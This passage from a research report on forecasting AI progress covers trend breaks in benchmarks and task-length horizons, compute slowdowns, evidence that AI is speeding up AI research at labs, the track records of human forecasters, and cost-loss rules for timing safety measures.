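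The fourth measure, based on a programming benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. But WeirdML V2 had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably, so it provides weak evidence that this kind of ability kept improving at its old pace.

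The conclusions held when Epoch AI prepared the data in four different ways, such as counting only new records or only the main releases of three large developers. But the winning pair of lines benefited from hindsight, because the researchers already knew that reasoning models would be worth separating from the others, and no forecaster knew that in mid-2024.

The task-length series had one break between February 2019 and November 2026, a rate of 0.13 a year, or two breaks, a rate of 0.26, if a possible second acceleration in late 2025 counts separately. With two events in less than eight years, the 95% interval for the rate is about 0.03 to 0.93 a year, which puts the chance of no break in the next three years anywhere from 6% to 91% (own calculation). A rate of 0.25 is therefore a reasonable assumption but not a measured property of AI progress. Assuming a constant rate is also a simplification,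 because the most likely causes of the next break, a slowdown in compute and AI's contribution to research, are more likely in some years than in others.

### How long a break goes unnoticed

A forecaster who knew about a break at once could simply switch to the new slope. In practice it takes many new models to establish one. Suppose the index goes from 8 to 15 points a year, five record models arrive each year, and each score has a random error of about 2 points. With *T* years of data after the break, the standard error of a slope fitted to the new models alone is roughly

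$$\frac{2\sqrt{12}}{T^{1.5}\sqrt{5}}$$

The change of 7 points a year reaches twice this standard error after about 11 months. If the forecaster can rule out a one-off jump, the new line can be made to start where the old one ended, and the wait falls to seven months. For a break half as large, the wait is about 18 months, or 11 if a jump can be ruled out (own calculation). Real delays will usually be longer. The calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the old slope and the date of the break, and even then the forecaster has only about a 50% chance of detecting the break by those times.

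The 2024 break took about that long to confirm. Epoch AI dates the break in the task-length series to October 2024. METR first warned of a possible speed-up five months later. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's update in early 2026 confirmed it, about 15 months after the break.

Secrecy can add to the delay. OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times as fast around February 2026, but outsiders only learned of this in November, when the company published the figures.

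### A slowdown in compute

Compute is the most obvious candidate for a break towards slower progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's trend. They assume that a model's task-length horizon, *Y*, depends only on its effective compute. This is training compute, *C*, multiplied by *A*, a measure of how much better algorithms have made each unit of compute. They also assume that algorithms improve only through experiments, which themselves take compute:

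$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

*E* is the compute spent on experiments. The larger β is, the faster new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, not the rate of breaks. In the long run, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of *E*.

Their other premises are that task length and total research compute both grew at constant rates up to 2025, and that training and experiments took steady shares of that compute. Together these imply

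$$\text{future growth of } Y = \frac{\text{past growth of } Y}{\text{past growth of compute}} \times \text{future growth of compute}$$

with growth measured in logarithms. If compute growth halves, the doubling time of task length doubles.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, which implies slower growth from about 2028, and assumed that the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue. Under these assumptions, AI with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% chance, the delay is seven years.

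A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them comes after it begins. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone that was due at the start of 2029 slips by one year, and one that was due at the start of 2032 slips by four (own calculation).

Whitfill and colleagues tested the assumed link between compute and task length by comparing models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained in nearly the same way at every size. On logarithmic axes, the relationship was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though it flattened somewhat at the top. A single slope for all the models explained 91% of the variation within groups. When they included diminishing returns to compute, the projected delay in reaching week-long tasks at 50% success grew from two years to seven. They don't consider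 evidence from two families decisive.

The strongest objection to the proportional rule is the acceleration itself. The doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, which nearly doubled the growth rate. If the rule were right, compute growth would have had to speed up by as much, from about fourfold a year to about fifteenfold (own calculation). Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. *METR Time Horizons* also concludes that developers made much of their recent progress without raising compute costs any faster than before, and infers that capabilities depend less on compute than forecasters had thought. The reply is that developers could expand reinforcement learning quickly only while it took a small share of spending, so total compute could again determine how fast capabilities improve.

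The acceleration has also made the published dates too late. Starting from about 40 hours in November 2026, task length would reach a month of work (167 hours) in early 2028 if it went back to doubling every seven months. Even at half that growth rate, it would get there in spring 2029, about four years earlier than in the paper's slowdown scenario (both dates are own calculations).

It is also unclear when the slowdown will begin. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that revenue at frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. More revenue pays for more chips, so spending plans from 2025 may understate what developers will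 buy. However, no developer's compute can grow faster than total capacity indefinitely.

### AI speeding up AI research

AI that helps build better AI could cause a break in the other direction, because each improvement would speed up work on the next. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data.

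Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed in late 2025.

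METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check the attribution to AI because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The public scores also fit other explanations. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a jump with no change in slope, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

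The distinction affects forecasts less than it seems to. METR's trend rises about 29 points a year, compared with roughly 15 before the break, and dprkay's version rises about 25. After another year, the two forecasts would differ by only 4 points, while a jump with no change of slope would leave the score 14 points below METR's trend (own calculation).

The newest score doesn't settle whether the trend has changed. In December, Anthropic mentioned an internal model that scored 186.3 on its index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Lifland 2026, *Seth Lifland's Shortform*). That gap equals about three months of progress at the new slope and more than five at the old one (own calculation), so which slope the score supports depends on when Anthropic finished the model.

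nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread running since 2024, accepts the break but disputes its cause. OpenAI's models sped up by a factor of about two in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have been responsible. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but did so by a similar factor in late 2025. Both companies may simply have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. If so, the industry has had one break that reached two companies in turn, and there is less reason to expect another doubling. The estimate that includes all developers' models fits this better, since it shows an acceleration of only 1.4 times. METR offers different readings of that lower figure, for example that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

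The case for a feedback depends on how much faster researchers would have to work to produce the acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats progress as the combination of growing compute and improving algorithms. If compute keeps its old growth rate, algorithms have to account for all of the acceleration. If algorithms normally supply half to two-thirds of progress, doubling the total rate means improving them 2.5 to 3 times as fast (own calculation). Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, speeding up algorithms by a given factor requires speeding up labour by the square of that factor. Allowing for some uncertainty about the size of the acceleration, Cotra estimates that labour would have to speed up by a factor of 4 to 9.

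Cotra then raises the figure to perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. AI's contribution has to keep growing just to sustain the new rate of progress. The main uncertainty in any forecast of runaway acceleration is whether that contribution grows fast enough to compound.

Other developers report less. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that its researchers were producing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress would probably lag behind those measures because research has many bottlenecks. OpenAI published more data in a November report of the same name. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) cites that report as evidence against METR's conclusion, because researchers' use of coding agents had grown about 900% since July while the number of experiments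 per researcher had almost levelled off. The number of experiments is a closer measure of scientific progress than lines of code, though better-chosen experiments could speed up research even if their number didn't grow.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found in October "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some of the work. Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. But according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

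Both statements could be true. If new ideas are becoming harder to find, a lab might need AI's help just to keep its old pace, and its index would show no break. The lab may also have changed between the report and the interview. Kavukcuoglu gave no rate to compare with METR's 1.9, so his remark is weak evidence of a break at Google DeepMind.

Anthropic's reporting shows that the feedback from AI into AI research can pass a warning level before anyone announces it. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the company's report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models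 as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in its assessment because its most concrete evaluations were saturated and no longer captured improvements.

### Do causal models reach further than fitted lines?

Ecologists distinguish statistical models, which extend patterns found in past data, from process-based models, which calculate an outcome from mechanisms such as births, deaths and feeding. A process-based model is more likely to work in conditions that the data don't cover, such as a warmer climate, provided that the same mechanisms still operate. But the forecaster has to know the mechanisms, their constants and their future inputs. In populations simulated by Petchey and colleagues, even forecasts made with the right equation soon failed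 when the growth rate was slightly wrong.

Whitfill and colleagues' equations are a very simple process-based model of AI progress. Unlike a line fitted to METR's data, they can represent a compute slowdown that hasn't happened yet. But they would not have predicted the 2024 acceleration, because compute growth was fairly steady. The proportional rule would have kept the seven-month doubling and missed by as much as the fitted line did. Whitfill and colleagues tested the assumed relationship between compute and task length, which is easier than forecasting later models.

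The result also depends heavily on which mechanisms the model includes. The main version leaves out labour, so it rules out feedback from AI researchers. In an appendix version that adds human labour, with two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research, halving compute growth would cut the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%.

That version assumes research staff grow 1.6-fold a year. If AI also multiplied effective labour tenfold every year, task length would grow about a quarter faster than before under the same equation, even if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year (own calculation, using the appendix's constants and long-run formula). A one-time tenfold gain would not be enough, because labour would have to keep growing at that rate. Two forecasters with nearly the same causal model could therefore predict breaks in opposite directions, depending on how much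 they expect AI to contribute to research.

A causal model extends the forecast limit only if its inputs are easier to predict than the outcome. This is partly true of compute, because developers order chips and build data centres well before they train models on them. A forecaster who watches those orders might see a slowdown before it affects any model's score, instead of waiting most of a year for the new slope to stand out from the noise. AI's contribution to research gives no comparable early warning, and the companies hold the best measurements of it.

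## Skill at different lead times in recorded AI forecasts

Human forecasters can use information that a fitted line leaves out, such as chip orders, rumours about unreleased models or a suspicion that the trend has just broken. If their judgement is good, their forecasts should stay useful further ahead than an extrapolated line does. Several groups have recorded enough dated predictions to test this roughly.

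*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey to track what experts and the public believe about AI. The panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecasters either finished in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament or were certified for their accuracy by the company Good Judgment. In 2022 the institute held a tournament on catastrophic risks with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 questions with known answers.

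Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast the year ahead. Most were early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario of very fast progress. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo, later graded it in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned benchmark forecasts in 2021 and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* and an earlier post. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer and LEAP panellist Benjamin Todd compared his own and other people's forecasts with 18 months of progress.

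### Fourteen dated forecasts

The table lists forecasts from these records, sorted by lead time. FrontierMath and MATH test mathematics, SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench Pro test programming, and Cybench tests hacking. Revenue is annualised.

| Question | Forecaster and date | Lead time | Central forecast (interval) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 3 months | 85% | 74.5% |
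| Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 8 months | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Task length at 50% success, end of 2026 | Cotra, March 2026 | 10 months | over 100 hours | about 40 hours in November |
| The same | Cotra, January 2026 | 1 year | 24 hours (15–40) | about 40 hours in November |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 1 year | 40% | 40.7% |
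| Cybench, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 1 year | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 1 year | 88% | 80.9% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 1 year | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd, August 2025 | 16 months | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd, August 2025 | 16 months | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
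| Revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 17 months | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Gold-level AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 tournament | 3 years | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | July 2025 |
| MATH, June 2025 | Steinhardt's forecasters, August 2021 | 4 years | 52% | 50% by June 2022 |
| Date AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | 30 years | about 2054 | September 2026 |

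Ten of the fourteen forecasts were too low or too late, three were too high and one was almost exact. This counts the LEAP forecast as too low, since the 80% task length was probably 7 to 10 hours by November.

### Errors by lead time

The one-year survey was fairly accurate on benchmarks. On the four scored in percentages (the three in the table and OSWorld, a test of computer use), the median forecast was off by an average of 10 percentage points. A forecast of "no change" would have been off by 40, so the survey's skill score was 0.75. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. If the higher scores from after that announcement are used as the baseline, the skill score falls to 0.67 (own calculations).

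The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. Epoch AI reports that the median of forecasts made before the o3 announcement was about 30% too low, while the median of those made afterward was about 10% too high. These errors largely cancelled out in the combined forecast.

Todd's forecast for the same benchmark, FrontierMath, had a lead time only four months longer than the one-year survey's but was much less accurate. It was off by a factor of 33 in the odds of solving a problem, while the survey's largest benchmark error, on Cybench, was a factor of 2.8 (own calculation). Corrections to faulty FrontierMath problems in June 2026 account for some of the difference, but the record score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

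Four extra months can't explain such a gap. It matters more that Todd's forecast covered 2026, when progress was faster than almost anyone expected. The LEAP experts also forecast 2026, looking only eight months ahead. They answered between 20 April and 11 May, when the best measured task length at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, a gain they had expected to take most of the year. Todd says the 3-hour mark was passed in April. These records therefore don't show errors growing steadily with lead time, because the year being forecast mattered at least as much.

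The largest miss was on mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the December 2024 survey as the largest of AI researchers at that time. Todd puts its median date at about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each. AI solved one 21 months after the survey. Todd had given this a 7% chance by December 2027, having expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making original discoveries.

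A median date doesn't show how likely forecasters thought an early result was. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people answering *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a median of December 2035, but they put 26.5% of their probability before 2030. The question counts only a proof that an AI produces independently and a journal publishes after peer review. A planner who saw the whole distribution would have been less surprised by an early result than one who saw only the median.

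Median forecasts for distant events are also unstable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 2023 researcher survey gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey. When the organisers asked instead about the full automation of all occupations, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions sound similar, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view of the timing.

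### A scenario that ran too fast

*AI 2027* erred mostly in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that its quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July a preliminary update put the figure at about 75%. At a constant pace, the delay grows in proportion to lead time. An event that the scenario places 12 months after publication would arrive 6.5 months late at 65% of the predicted pace and four months late at 75%. For an event 24 months out, the delays would be 13 and eight months (own calculation).

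The grade depends on how the measures are combined. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, or 84% using the median. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider the second method worse. For task length alone, progress was 1.04 times as fast as their model implied but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they originally published, which contained an error. Revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario in 2025 and well ahead in 2026. The scenario describes the course of events its creators thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecast, so some delay was to be expected.

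Cotra's revision of a 2026 forecast was in the right direction but probably did not make it more accurate, which shows how hard it is to correct an error partway through the forecast period. In March 2026, after METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the January forecast of task length from 24 hours to over 100 hours. In November, task length was about 40 hours, 0.7 doublings above the first forecast and 1.3 below the second. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 50 hours at the end of December, and both forecasts will have missed by about one doubling (own calculation).

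### People against extended lines

LEAP's survey question on task length opened on 20 April. Extrapolating from 1.5 hours on that date to the end of the year gives 3.4 hours with the old seven-month doubling time and 6.4 hours with a four-month doubling time (own calculation). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The experts' median almost exactly matched an extension of the pre-2024 trend, even though METR had by then confirmed that the trend was faster. Todd's forecast of 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, was close to the faster trend and looks much better.

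Further ahead, the experts expected progress to slow. Their median date for an 80% task length of eight hours was 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. The seven-month line reaches eight hours in September 2027 and the four-month line in February 2027. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2030 implies a doubling time of about two and a half to three years (own calculation). If the 80% length was 7 to 10 hours in November 2026, models may already have reached eight hours. A forecaster could have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on compute, but so far expecting one has made the forecasts worse.

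Forecasters also seem to have underestimated progress on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier. In an undated snapshot, Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* has a median of about 68% (own calculation) for the record at the end of 2026, with a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more. The log-odds hindcasts for the same tier gave 83% to 89% for September, which was much closer to the actual record.

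Extrapolated trend lines also missed the acceleration. For FrontierMath as a whole, a log-odds line through the records at the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 gives 55% to 60% for September 2026, while the actual result was 94% (own calculation). Most human forecasts had larger errors. On revenue, many people in the AI Digest survey based their forecasts on growth of two to three times a year. Tripling the true starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is too low but closer than the survey's median forecast of $16 billion.

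The 2022 tournament also covered nuclear weapons, climate technology and other subjects. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the past trend. Taking the median of all their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the extended trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued, which such rules predict well.

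Trend extrapolation has also had at least one clear success. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extrapolate trends had long predicted that AI would overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were probably level with skilled humans on its forecasting test (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

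Judgement did help when forecasters used it to choose between trends. Cotra's January forecast allowed for a faster trend, which made its error about a quarter smaller than it would have been using the old trend alone. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible hedge, but when two trends diverge, a forecast halfway between them gets steadily worse once one of them proves right. By the end of 2025 he had moved to the faster trend, and his forecasts improved.

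### Scatter and shared bias

If forecasters' errors were mostly personal, asking more people would fix them. Suppose each person's error is a bias *b* that everybody shares plus an independent deviation with standard deviation σ. The average forecast of *n* people then has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If the shared bias *b* and the personal scatter σ are both one doubling, a single forecaster's typical error is 1.4 doublings. A combined forecast from 277 experts, the number who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), would have a typical error of 1.0 doublings, and adding thousands more experts wouldn't noticeably lower it (own calculation). Taking medians improved the tournament's forecasts, which shows that personal scatter was large, but a shared bias remained on AI benchmarks.

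The tournament also shows that the bias was specific to AI. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on three AI benchmarks and the Olympiad, compared with 24.6% from experts. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

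The direction of the error depends heavily on who is asked. *2025 in AI predictions* reviewed a convenience sample of public predictions about 2025 and found that most had overestimated AI's advances, but it warned that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to be those who expect rapid progress. Todd's impression is that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Forecasters did not underestimate everything about AI. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment by now.

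Individual forecasters' uncertainty ranges were more reliable than their shared misses suggest. In the AI Digest survey, about 80% of respondents' 80% intervals should have contained the outcome on each question. The actual share was between 70% and 87% on the five AI benchmarks but only 58% on revenue, and it averaged 77% over all seven questions (own calculation). These were one-year forecasts by people who follow AI closely, and nobody has shown that ranges for five or ten years ahead are as reliable.

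Sarma and colleagues report that machine-learning researchers in Steinhardt's experiment had become better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating benchmark scores. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt did best.

### How many independent misses?

Ten low forecasts out of thirteen misses looks like strong evidence of bias. If each miss were equally likely to fall on either side, ten or more would be too low only 4.6% of the time. But that calculation treats the misses as independent, and most of them reflect the same acceleration. If every pair of *n* errors has a correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as

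$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent errors. With thirteen misses and a correlation of 0.5, this is fewer than two (own calculations).

How wrong the superforecasters look on the tournament's four AI outcomes depends on whether those outcomes were independent. They gave the outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the outcomes were independent, the probability of all four would be about 1 in 32,000, which would make the superforecasters' view of AI look absurd. But if one fast-progress scenario would produce all four, the joint probability could be as high as 2.3% (own calculation). The superforecasters were probably still wrong about AI, but a single history in which progress was fast can't show by how much.

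Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also overstates how often they were too low. A benchmark record can't go down, so a forecast for the end of 2026 that is too low can fail months early, while one that is too high can't fail until the deadline passes. Similarly, a median date of 2054 can already have proved too late, but a prediction that something will happen by 2030 can't yet have proved too early. Six of the table's fourteen forecasts concern dates that were still in the future in early December 2026. Without them, five forecasts were too low and two too high, and a split at least that lopsided towards low forecasts would arise by chance 23% of the time (own calculation). The low forecasts that have already failed were still wrong, some of them by a huge margin. But they can't show how common underestimates are, especially at long lead times, where almost the only forecasts that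 can be scored yet are those already shown to be underestimates.

The table also has a selection bias, because people write about forecasts that turned out surprisingly well or badly. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* criticizes both sides of the argument over long-range forecasting for picking examples that suit them. It also found that many old forecasts were too vague to score. Sarma and colleagues propose frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of each group's accuracy. That would produce many more cases at short lead times, though cases from a few years of tournaments would still be affected by the same few trend breaks.

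### Long-range judgement outside AI

Records at much longer lead times have to come from other fields. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and which borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasters, 13 in 1988 and 34 in 1997, included specialists and educated generalists.

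The measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Between lead times of five and 25 years, specialists' scores worsened from 0.02 to 0.05 on nuclear weapons and from 0.06 to 0.15 on borders, but the baselines' scores worsened too. The table gives the specialists' skill, calculated here from rounded scores, against a forecast of "no change" and against a rule that assigns every country the average rate of change.

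| Lead time | Nuclear weapons, against "no change" | Nuclear weapons, against average rate | Borders, against "no change" | Borders, against average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 25 years | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The second baseline is hard to beat because it uses the true rate of change, which nobody knew at the time. Specialists still showed considerable skill in 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons. On borders, forecasters showed little skill against that baseline, and specialists did no better than generalists. So a 25-year forecast can be informative, but the forecaster's expertise in the subject doesn't guarantee that it will be.

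Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose questions that forecasters had a chance of answering well. Borders and nuclear status change slowly, and much of the skill was in telling risky countries from safe ones. The nuclear result depends on three events, the declarations by India, Pakistan and North Korea, some of which count several times. The answer scale had steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of judgements were zero. Participants spent about a minute on each country, so more careful forecasts might have been more accurate.

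Because we observe only one history, even a long run of good scores can't rule out that forecasters underestimated the risk of a rare disaster. The nuclear specialists gave lower probabilities of nuclear war than the generalists did, and scored better because no war came. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse on that question, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against the generalists' 0.73.

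AI capabilities change much faster than borders. Someone who predicted in 1997 that most borders would stay the same was usually right in 2022, but a prediction that AI benchmark scores would stay the same has been wrong within months. Good short-term forecasts also don't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

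## What accuracy and warning time safety planning needs

A forecast with a poor record can still be good enough to act on. The accuracy needed depends on how much protection costs, how much harm it would prevent and how long it takes to put in place. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for weighing the cost of protection against the harm it would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protection costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if a harmful event happened. Somebody who pays for protection spends *C* whatever happens. Somebody who doesn't loses *L* with probability *p*, which is *pL* on average. Protection is therefore the cheaper choice on average when

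$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

*GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, explains that when a user is choosing whether to protect against a possible event, all a forecaster needs to know about that user is the ratio *C*/*L*, the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. In an example from *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015), if the chance of rain is 10%, people with a ratio below 10% should protect themselves and everyone else should take the risk.

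A vague forecast can be enough when a precaution costs little compared with the damage it would prevent. METR's task-length horizon was about 40 hours in November 2026. A year later it would be about 400 hours if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, but only about 130 if it went back to doubling every seven. A forecaster who can't choose between these rates might put the chance of AI completing month-long tasks (167 hours) by then anywhere from 30% to 90%. Suppose a monitoring system would cost a developer $5 million and prevent $100 million of damage if AI reached that level. The system is worth building if the chance is above 5%, so the developer should build it even if the true chance is only 30% (own calculation, with invented probabilities and costs).

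Now suppose more research narrows the range to between 55% and 65%. The developer would still build the system, and would still reject a measure that cost $95 million and prevented the same damage. The better forecast could change the decision only for measures costing between $30 million and $90 million.

*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) argues that if farmers understand a forecast correctly, researchers can test whether it benefits them by checking whether they change their decisions. Decisions are easier to measure than harvests or income, which depend on many other things. The same test would suit AI safety, where the harms may be too rare to count. A developer could write down what it would do without a forecast and compare that with what it does after seeing one.

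To measure how much a forecast is worth, meteorologists compare users' average expenses:

$$V = \frac{E_{\text{base}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{base}} - E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

*E*base is the expense of a user who knows only how often the event usually happens, and *E*perfect is the expense of a user with perfect forecasts. The first user compares the usual frequency with *C*/*L*, as *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020) describes. A forecast is most valuable to users whose *C*/*L* equals that frequency, according to *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023). This is because, without a forecast, they would pay the same on average whether they always protected themselves or never did.

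Forecasts can stay valuable further ahead if they give probabilities. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) added random variation to an AI weather model so that it produced many forecasts instead of one. Ten days ahead, the single forecast's value for predicting unusually high or low readings was at most 0.07, compared with 0.32 for the varied forecasts. Extra training had also made the average forecast more accurate, so the probabilities don't account for all of the gain. But a single forecast can't be best for users with different cost-loss ratios, and neither can a single date for an AI milestone.

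The rule is harder to apply to catastrophes. If a $10 million precaution would prevent a $100 billion loss, the threshold is 0.01%, and no track record in AI forecasting can show whether a probability is above or below that. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is under 0.01% would take about 30,000 independent cases without a catastrophe (own calculation). A threshold this low would also justify more precautions than anybody can afford, so planners would have to rank them, for example by how much expected loss each prevents per dollar.

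The threshold also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $50 million and would prevent losses of $200 million to the developer and $4.8 billion to everyone else. The threshold is 25% for the developer and 1% for society. If the chance of harm is 10%, the developer saves money by doing nothing, although society would be better off with the safeguard (own calculation). This conflict would remain even if the forecast were more accurate, though a law could remove it.

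Real decisions also have more than two options, since a developer can delay a release, restrict access or add monitoring. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) extends the cost-loss approach to such choices and checks whether the costs users expect match those they incur.

### Required warning time

The required warning time is the time between deciding on a protection and having it working, including approval, construction and testing. If this is shorter than the forecast limit, which is how far ahead a forecast is accurate enough, planners can use the forecast to decide when to start. Otherwise they have to start on weaker evidence or find a way to respond faster.

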